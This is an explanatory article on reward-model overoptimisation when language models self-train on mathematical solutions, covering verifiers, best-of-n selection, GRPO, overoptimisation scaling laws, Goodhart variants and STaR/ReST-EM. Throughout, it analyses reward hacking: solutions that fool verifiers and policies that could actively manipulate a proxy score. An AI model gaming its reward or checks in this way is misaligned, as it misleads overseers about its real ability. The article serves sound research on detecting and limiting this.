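# Reward-model overoptimisation when language models train repeatedly on their own mathematical solutions

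## How a model trains on its own solutions and how it is scored

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate a large amount of human writing, then train it further on particular skills, such as mathematics. Worked solutions by human experts are slow and expensive to collect, so since about 2022 much of this further training has used solutions written by the model itself. In this process, called self-training, an automatic judge scores the solutions, the model learns from the ones that score well, and the improved model writes the next batch.

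The judge is the weak point because its score is usually a proxy for correct mathematics. Enough training on a proxy can raise the score while the model's mathematics stops improving or gets worse, which is called overoptimisation. The term "reward-model overoptimisation" comes from the case where the judge is itself a trained network, but the same problem occurs with other judges.

### One problem, four solutions

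Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, give this example of a school-level problem. Beth bakes four batches of cookies, two dozen to a batch, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? Suppose a model writes four solutions (invented here for illustration):

- A multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies, divides by 16 and answers 6.
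- B takes a batch to be one dozen, divides 48 by 16 and answers 3.
- C forgets to convert dozens into cookies, divides 8 by 16 and answers one half.
- D adds the 4 and the 2 and answers 6.

A verifier, which can be anything that judges a solution, then scores the four solutions. In this example it is a short program that compares the last number in each solution with the stored answer, 6. It accepts A and D, even though D is nonsense, because it checks only the last number. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that solutions like A and D become more probable and the others less probable. In this setting the model is usually called the policy, meaning the probability distribution over all the solutions it might write. The updated policy writes four new solutions, and the process repeats.

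### Filtering and reinforcement

The simpler of the two common ways to update the model is to discard the rejected solutions and fine-tune on the rest, training the model to imitate them as if a person had written them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this in rounds, keeping only solutions whose final answer was correct. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original pretrained model to avoid overfitting. Solutions can also be filtered by a learned score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes sampling 10 to 30 or more solutions per problem and keeping either the best for each problem or the best overall. Keeping the best overall can leave some problems out. In Lambert's worked table of five problems, the five highest scores include two solutions to one problem and none to another.

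The other way is reinforcement learning. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) explains that filtered fine-tuning collects a whole batch of solutions from a fixed earlier policy, while standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the latest one. Reinforcement learning also uses wrong solutions, lowering their probability where a filter would discard them. The two methods are still closely related. Zelikman and colleagues point out that if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the simplest reinforcement rule multiplies the contribution of every wrong solution by zero, which has the same effect as filtering it out.

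Most of the later experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second large network to predict how much reward to expect, and measured each solution against the prediction. GRPO drops that network and measures each solution against the model's other attempts at the same problem. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

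A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the solution, and a negative one lowers it. Here are the numbers for Beth's cookies, first with the answer-comparing program and then with a hypothetical grader who reads the steps.

| Solution | Final answer | Reward from program | Advantage | Reward from step-reader | Advantage |
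|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | ½ | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 6 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the program, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5; with the step-reader, they are 0.25 and about 0.43. The program gives D the same push as A.

Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all the attempts agree. In a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, a lone success under a one-or-zero reward would have an advantage of about +7.9, even if it were a fluke like D. Some later variants drop the division, but they learn less from hard problems that only one attempt solved. If all the attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem that round.

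### Where the reward comes from

The cookie program is an answer key, and training on rewards of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A reward model doesn't need a key when it scores a solution. Cobbe and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, using examples they had marked right or wrong by final answer alone. Reward models that score each step are called process reward models.

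A third source is the model itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to a problem, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded solutions that reached it. An answer used this way is called a pseudo-label. For Beth's cookies, the vote gives the correct answer, 6. But if two of the four solutions had made B's mistake and the other two had disagreed with each other, the vote would have given 3, and training would have rewarded that wrong answer.

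Finally, the model can write its solution in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every inference. This is the strictest of the four, but it has one gap, which Gupta and Joshi (2026) stress in *Checking the Checkers*. The checker certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot determine whether that statement captures the intended problem.

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, whatever its source. The true reward is what the designer wants, which here is correct mathematics. Nobody can measure the true reward directly at scale, so experimenters often use an answer key or a larger trusted model in its place and call the result the gold reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without earning true reward.

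A false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct one that it rejects, for instance because the model wrote 0.5 and the answer key has 1/2. If 40 of 100 solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts 36 of those and 6 of the 60 wrong ones, both error rates are 10% and one accepted solution in seven is wrong. On harder problems, where only 10 solutions in 100 are correct, a verifier with the same error rates accepts 9 correct solutions and 9 wrong ones, so half of the solutions the model trains on are wrong.

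Whether a solution counts as a false positive also depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that D is a false positive if the true reward is valid reasoning, but not an error if the true reward is a correct final number.

### Distance, selection and repeated attempts

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of how far training moves the policy from its starting point. For each solution the new policy writes, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the solution's new probability to its old one, then averages the results. Suppose a policy gives the answers 6 and 3 with equal probability, and after training gives 6 nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. Many training runs subtract a small multiple of the divergence from the objective, with a coefficient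 of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues. Drift matters because a learned verifier is trained on solutions from a particular policy, and that training becomes less useful as the new policy moves further away.

Best-of-n uses a verifier without any training. The model writes n solutions, the verifier scores them, and the user gets the top one; the weights stay as they were. If a learned verifier gives A to D the scores 0.80, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.30, best-of-4 returns B and its wrong answer, with a perfect solution sitting in the pile. Selecting in this way also amounts to a shift of the policy, and the usual formula for the size of the shift is ln n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound, and the true figure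 can be far lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) has an example in which the divergence never passes ln 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes. (A policy with only two equally likely answers behaves this way, since even certainty about one of them is just ln 2 from the start.)

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one try, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k tries. Pass@k doesn't require selecting one solution, so the pile above would count as a success. For a single problem with success probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves the problem one time in a hundred has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%.

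Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 5%. If training changes these rates to 90% and 0%, pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 45%, while pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%.

### The test sets

A few collections of problems recur throughout the research:

- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems by human writers, Beth's cookies among them, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. About 1,300 of them form the test.
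- MATH has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects, with difficulty from 1 to 5. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced it, with a program that compares final answers exactly. Of the problems, 7,500 are for training and 5,000 for testing.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH test problems, and is cheaper to run.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Each year brings 30 problems, all with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and researchers treat each year as a separate test. One problem is worth more than three percentage points, so small differences mean little.

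### Three ways to gain points without gaining ability

A model's score may rise because its mathematics has improved, because the verifier accepts wrong solutions, because the model chooses better among answers it could already reach, or because the test is familiar. These causes require different remedies, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing them.

The ways a model can fool the verifier range from D's lucky addition to the late stage of overoptimisation, when the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for lucky answers by reading solutions to the GSM8K problems that their models got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had reached the right answer on 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound on 24 of them. For the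 model after reinforcement learning, the figure was 23 of 25. These results are more reassuring about pass@k than about training, because we can infer little from one sound solution per problem about the share of unsound solutions that a verifier would also reward.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems for which a program can check every step. On problems harder than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid solutions had no grammar or arithmetic errors but used the wrong quantities. The 31.6% rate probably does not carry over to other settings, because all answers in the dataset lie between 0 and 22, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

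Some cases are less clear. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a problem that asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, tested odd numbers near 200,162 for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The answer is correct and the method is sound, but the model did not use the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

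When a model gets better at choosing among answers it could already reach, the change is harder to detect because every solution involved may be good, so pass@k is a useful measure. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority votes but did not change pass@k. Yue and colleagues found that, across several model families, trained models scored higher at k = 1, but base models caught up and overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. They concluded that this kind of training adds no new reasoning and often narrows what the model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same reversal for Qwen3-14B, where training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

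The crossing does not always occur. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and saw pass@1 rise from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They too interpret this as better selection, which must be right for most problems because the model could already reach the answer, but better selection does not explain the 2.4-point gain in coverage as well.

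Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the larger conclusion. Training typically samples about eight solutions per problem. A single success in eight suggests p of around 1/8, at which pass@256 is indistinguishable from 100%, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 and may well narrow the range of solutions. Average pass@256 could therefore fall even if the model makes real gains on other problems. They tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, and some did become solvable, though as training went on, more problems became unsolvable than solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is decent evidence, but not proof, that new ability is possible. A model with a one-in-a-thousand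 chance of solving a problem would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so some of the "new" solutions may be ones the base model could already produce, but rarely.

The remaining possible explanation is that the model is familiar with the problems. The extreme case is contamination, where the training data contains test problems or close copies of them, but repetition alone can produce a milder version. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the MATH training problems for 20 passes. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its pass@1 on MATH-500, which it had not trained on in those passes, stayed at about 72%.

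## Searching against a fixed learned checker (2021–2022)

Overoptimisation in mathematics first appeared in best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n never changes the policy, so if accuracy falls as n grows, the cause must be the selection.

### The GSM8K verifier

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on the GSM8K training problems and sampled 100 solutions to each, about 750,000 in all. They trained a verifier on these solutions, each labelled correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and selected the one the verifier scored highest.

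"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) reports fine-tuning the solution-writing model for only two passes over the data. With more passes, the model's pass@1 kept improving, but its solutions became too alike and its pass@100 fell. The verifier was trained to predict, after every token, the probability that the solution was correct. A version that scored only complete solutions learned faster but soon overfitted. One possible explanation, according to the paper, is that scoring every token pushes the network to judge the reasoning throughout, while a single score at the end lets it memorise the correct answers.

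With the verifier's help, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model's accuracy rose only until n reached about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of a wider search.

Suppose that, on one problem, the model writes a wrong solution that outscores every correct one once in 3,000 attempts. A search through 100 solutions has a 3% chance of including such a solution, and a search through 3,200 has a 66% chance. If the model often solves the problem, the smaller search already includes plenty of correct solutions, so the extra sampling only adds to the risk of selecting a wrong one.

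Such solutions probably exist because the verifier was not really checking the mathematics. A large solution-writer with a small verifier did much better than a small solution-writer with a large verifier, and even small verifiers were useful. Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the verifier may often use fairly coarse heuristics to tell a given model's good solutions from its bad ones.

They also found that letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer partly remedied the problem, because an incorrect solution that happens to rank first can be outvoted. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

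### A gold model in place of people

Learning how the fall depends on the verifier requires varying the verifier and measuring the true reward many times. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, though not in mathematics. Their prompts were general written instructions of the kind OpenAI had used to train InstructGPT, an early assistant model. The true reward for such prompts is human preference, which is expensive to collect.

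They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the people. This gold model scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring response counted as better. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

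The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and measuring gold reward R from the starting policy's average, they fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at the start, and β how strongly it harms later. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method, so α differs between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

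Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying out candidates, not by deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using results up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known defect, an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small shifts.

### Where the true reward peaks

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd, and it reaches zero at

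d = α / 2β,

where the gold reward is α²/4β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, or

d = exp(α/β − 1).

The gold reward there is β times d, and it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, and reward in standard deviations of the gold score, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. The number of samples n at the peak satisfies ln n − (n − 1)/n = 4. For large n, (n − 1)/n is almost 1, so ln n is almost 5 and n is about 147.

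| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

With best-of-n sampling, ten samples capture five-sixths of the available gain, and taking seven times as many samples as the optimum loses only 5% of it. Extra samples do little harm because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues saw the divergence grow roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly doubles d, the square root of the divergence.

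### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all reward model sizes and only β changed. In the example above, halving β would double the peak reward and move the peak to d = 4, or 24 million samples.

Training the reward model on more data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training once on four times as many improved it substantially.

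The larger policy apparently did not exploit the proxy any faster than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The evidence is weak because Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

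Adding a KL penalty, a common practice, let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings.

They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used up far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe limit for one method is no guide to a safe limit for the other. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold peak. (Their formula also implies that retraining the proxy between rounds would raise the final gold reward.)

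Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found the same rise and fall in quality. Some runs did best after a quarter of one pass over the data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall seems more dependable than the exact equation for it.

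### How much data a reward model needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

In their model, the true reward of each possible response is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the starting policy picks responses without regard to reward, a policy within divergence K of it can gain at most σ√(2K) in reward, however accurate its information about the rewards.

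The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of all responses would suit a given prompt, the policy is in effect choosing the best of about 2pM candidates. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies, and Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable dataset and proxy can come within a constant factor of it.

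This implies that the optimisation budget K should grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The returns to data diminish sharply. Leaving aside p and the constants, doubling the gain requires multiplying log M by four, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts mixed mathematics with code and other topics. Aouad and colleagues raised M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy, for n up to 8,192. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that reward when the comparisons were noiseless, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. Growth proportional to M or to the square root of M fitted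 far worse.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, and very slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. The square root's advantage was statistically clear only for the two larger proxies, in the noise-free tests. The assumption of normally distributed rewards also fits mathematics poorly, because a solution is either right or wrong. A model that already solves a problem 40% of the time can improve by at most 60 percentage points, however much data is used.

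The law also sets only an upper limit on the gain, so it explains why true reward should stop rising but not why it should fall.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their results using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four versions of this effect.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose the proxy score X̂ is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. Choosing the highest proxy score then means choosing partly for true reward and partly for lucky noise. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected true reward at a proxy score of x̂ is

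E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the true reward and the noise both average zero and have equal variances, a response that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, the figure is 0.75. The proxy overstates the reward in both cases, but the expected true reward is always a positive multiple of the score, so this kind of error cannot make it fall as the score rises.

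Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over ordinary responses breaks down among the unusual ones that heavy optimisation reaches, which can make the true reward fall. For example, longer answers may be better across the range of lengths in the training data but worse beyond it. Gao and colleagues think that this breakdown accounts for most of β, the term that bends the curve downwards, and that regressional error shows up in the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score.

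In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that the fitted laws might break down for models that can. The "adversarial solutions" of Cobbe and colleagues are an example of extremal Goodhart instead, because the search turned up their model's rare mistakes without the model manipulating the proxy.

The reassuring formula for regressional error depends on the noise being independent of the true reward. For a mathematical verifier, this means that its errors must be spread equally widely over right and wrong solutions, but recent measurements suggest that many reward models do not meet this condition.

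### The same hump in mathematics

An informal best-of-n experiment on MATH problems reproduced the pattern with small open models. The experimenter trained classifiers on about 15,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions and used them to select the best of n new ones. The accuracy of the selected answers often rose and then fell. In a second version, the selection score also slightly favoured solutions that a stronger model considered wrong. Accuracy then dropped a long way before the original classifier's score changed much, so a small adversarial bias in a proxy could greatly reduce accuracy without an obvious sign.

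Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer the clearest account of why the curve turns. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest score among the correct solutions beats the highest score among the wrong ones. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. For small n, the higher mean tends to win. For large n, the wider spread wins, whatever the means. If correct solutions have the higher mean and wrong ones the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls, and setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate turning point:

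n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 0.7 for correct solutions and 1.0 for wrong ones, the turning point is about 260 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong solutions is 0.9 instead, the turning point is about 270,000 samples. Such a small difference in spread would be hard to notice in ordinary accuracy figures, but it determines whether overoptimisation is a practical concern.

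Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, with problems drawn from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections. Their six reward models all ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a general reward-model benchmark. Correct solutions scored higher on average throughout, and the scores of wrong solutions often varied more, with one reward model as the main exception. As n increased, best-of-n accuracy kept improving in some settings and levelled off or fell in others.

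The formula also gives a stopping rule. The rule fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores seen so far, treats the higher-scoring group as the correct solutions, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated turning point. With the reward model most prone to overoptimisation, it saved computation and improved accuracy on the datasets where accuracy would otherwise have fallen. It depends on the higher-scoring group being the correct one, which is least certain on hard problems.

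### Search that discards partial solutions

Best-of-n uses the verifier only to score finished solutions. A search can also use it to drop weak partial solutions and spend the remaining computation on better ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this on GSM8K and MATH with two 7-billion-parameter models. After each step, the verifier scored the partial solutions and the search extended only the top eighth. One type of verifier estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution, and the other was a process reward model.

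They compared search with plain repeated sampling on coverage, measured as pass@k, where k is the number of finished solutions. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led by more than 20 points at k = 1, but it was behind at k = 16 and trailed by about 5 points at k = 32. On MATH, search with the other verifier fell behind at k = 4 and trailed by about 20 points at k = 32. Search trailed even though it also generated and discarded many partial solutions, which k does not count.

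The deficit grew with problem difficulty. For one of the two models at 32 solutions, it was 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 on the hardest. When the training data for the model and verifier left out the hardest level, it was 33 points. These verifiers were least reliable on hard problems, where search can help most because correct paths are rare.

Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the failures to steps where the verifier had discarded every viable path. The true share may be lower, because they counted a path as viable if any of 4 or 16 continuations reached the right final answer, even by luck. The search's coverage mostly kept rising with the number of solutions, though more slowly than that of repeated sampling, so these results differ in kind from the fall that Cobbe and colleagues saw.

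### The ceiling set by false positives

Even when accuracy never falls, false positives can stop it from reaching 100%. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out the limit exactly for a single problem. Let π be the share of the model's solutions that are correct. Set a very high threshold on the verifier's score, and let r be the number of times likelier a correct solution is to pass it than a wrong one. As n grows, best-of-n accuracy approaches

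rπ / (rπ + 1 − π).

When both error rates are 10% and the checker can only accept or reject, r is 9. The ceiling is then 86% when 40% of the solutions are correct and 50% when only 10% are, however many samples are drawn. These are the same proportions worked out earlier.

A graded score can do better if r keeps increasing as the threshold rises. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n accuracy on a problem can fall only if, somewhere on the scale, a higher score goes with lower odds of being correct. In that case, the verifier's ROC curve, which plots correct solutions accepted against wrong ones accepted, is not concave. In the account by Yano and colleagues, the wide spread of scores for wrong solutions has this effect. Nearly every solution at the very top of the scale is wrong, so r and the ceiling both shrink towards zero.

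Accuracy at small n depends mostly on how the verifier treats middling solutions, and accuracy at large n on how it treats the few it scores highest. Good results at small n therefore don't guarantee good results at large n. On GSM8K, verifiers of 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well at small n but diverged as n grew. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the verifier, any results up to some n are compatible with an eventual accuracy near zero or near 100%.

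This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that their formula extrapolated well from 1,000 samples to 60,000. The theorem concerns what an arbitrary verifier might do on a single problem, while the formula describes an average over many prompts for a family of similar reward models. The pattern is probably real for that family, but a developer can't assume it holds for a new verifier.

Calling the verifier several times and taking the majority verdict helps only against random errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example where 40% of solutions are correct. If the verifier always accepts the same 90% of correct solutions and always rejects the other 10%, voting doesn't change which correct solutions are accepted, but wrong solutions that the verifier accepts more than half the time now pass every time, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct solution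 has a 60% chance of acceptance at each call, voting raises the ceiling from 46% to 53%.

False positives matter more when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this with programming tasks, where a model retries until its program passes a set of tests. With a penalty for wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for computation. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes is more likely to be wrong on a hard task.

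*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same in mathematics. Even with a 1% false-positive rate, about half of the accepted solutions are wrong if the verifier accepts one solution in 50. Human experts who re-marked accepted solutions confirmed that the proportion of wrong ones rises with the number of attempts a problem needs. Language-model judges underestimated that proportion.

The same ceiling may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider a policy trained with an accept-or-reject reward and a KL penalty. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the original policy restricted to solutions the verifier accepts, so the proportion of wrong solutions among the accepted ones stays the same. With no penalty, the outcome could be worse, because every policy that writes only accepted solutions earns the full reward, including one that writes only false positives.

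## Repeated training on the model's own correct answers (2022–2025)

From 2022, several groups moved from best-of-n selection to training models in rounds on their own solutions that passed a check. Most checked solutions against an answer key, which avoids the exploitable errors of a learned verifier but still accepts any solution that has the right final answer.

### STaR and its hints

Zelikman and colleagues applied STaR to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

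1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write one solution to each training problem.
2. Keep the solutions whose final answer matches the key.
3. For each failed problem, put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask for another solution. If the new solution reaches that answer, keep it and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and use the result in the next round.

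Without the third step, called rationalisation, the process stalls once the model stops solving new training problems, because failed problems add nothing to the data. Rationalisation helped a great deal with simple addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. It made little difference on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 3.1% before training to 10.1% after STaR without rationalisation and 10.7% with it. Hinted solutions covered only 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems.

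The hint also weakens the filter. A right answer is normally some evidence of sound reasoning, because unsound reasoning seldom leads to it. But a model that already has the answer can write any reasoning that ends in it. For example, given the answer 6 for Beth's cookies, it can add the 4 and the 2, which is unsound reasoning but passes the filter.

Suppose that 5% of a model's solutions to a hard problem are sound, and that 2% of the unsound ones reach the right answer by luck. Out of 100 solutions, filtering for correct answers keeps 5 sound ones and about 2 unsound ones. If a hint raises the share of sound solutions to 20% but also leads 60% of the unsound ones to the right answer, the filter keeps 20 sound solutions and 48 unsound ones. Since the training data omits the hint, the model learns to present unsound justifications of a hinted answer as if they were derivations.

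In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, rationalisation substantially increased the number of solutions that had the right answer but wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found circular arguments in their model's answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The model would state that the answer must have some property, then assert that the correct option has it, without further argument.

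Sampling more varied solutions in place of rationalisation made the models worse. More of their right answers came from wrong reasoning, and in the addition task their written working became nonsense.

### ReST-EM as expectation-maximisation

Google DeepMind's *Beyond Human Data* left out rationalisation and sampled many solutions to each problem. Its method, ReST-EM, is named after expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden.

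Let p_θ(y | x) be the probability that a policy with weights θ writes solution y to problem x, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The objective is the logarithm of the probability of success:

log Σ_y p_θ(y | x) r(x, y).

The sum runs over every possible solution, so nobody can compute it directly. ReST-EM works on a lower bound instead, using a second distribution q over solutions:

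E_q[log r(x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p_θ).

Each round raises the bound in two steps:

- **Sampling (the E-step).** With the policy fixed, the best q is proportional to r(x, y) p_θ(y | x), which is the current policy restricted to correct solutions. The team approximated it by sampling 32 solutions per problem and discarding the wrong ones. They kept at most 10 per problem so that easy problems would not dominate.
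- **Fitting (the M-step).** With q fixed, the best weights maximise the average of r(x, y) log p_θ(y | x) over the samples. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions that remain.

If both steps were exact, one round would be enough, because the fitted policy would produce only accepted solutions. More rounds can help in practice because 32 attempts often miss the correct solutions to hard problems, and because fine-tuning is imperfect.

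Each fitting step starts from the base model, to limit drift and overfitting to the task, so progress carries over between rounds only through the improved solutions. On programming problems, the team compared this with continuing to train the previous round's model. The two methods did about equally well on the benchmark they trained for, but restarting from the base model transferred much better to a second benchmark.

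ReST-EM raised the MATH test accuracy of PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, by 6.3 points, with most of the gain coming in the first round. Accuracy was 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, while a single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%. These differences are small enough to be noise. The team did not repeat the runs. In a separate experiment, accuracy fell slightly when they increased the number of training problems from 2,000 to 4,000, which they attributed to variance in fine-tuning.

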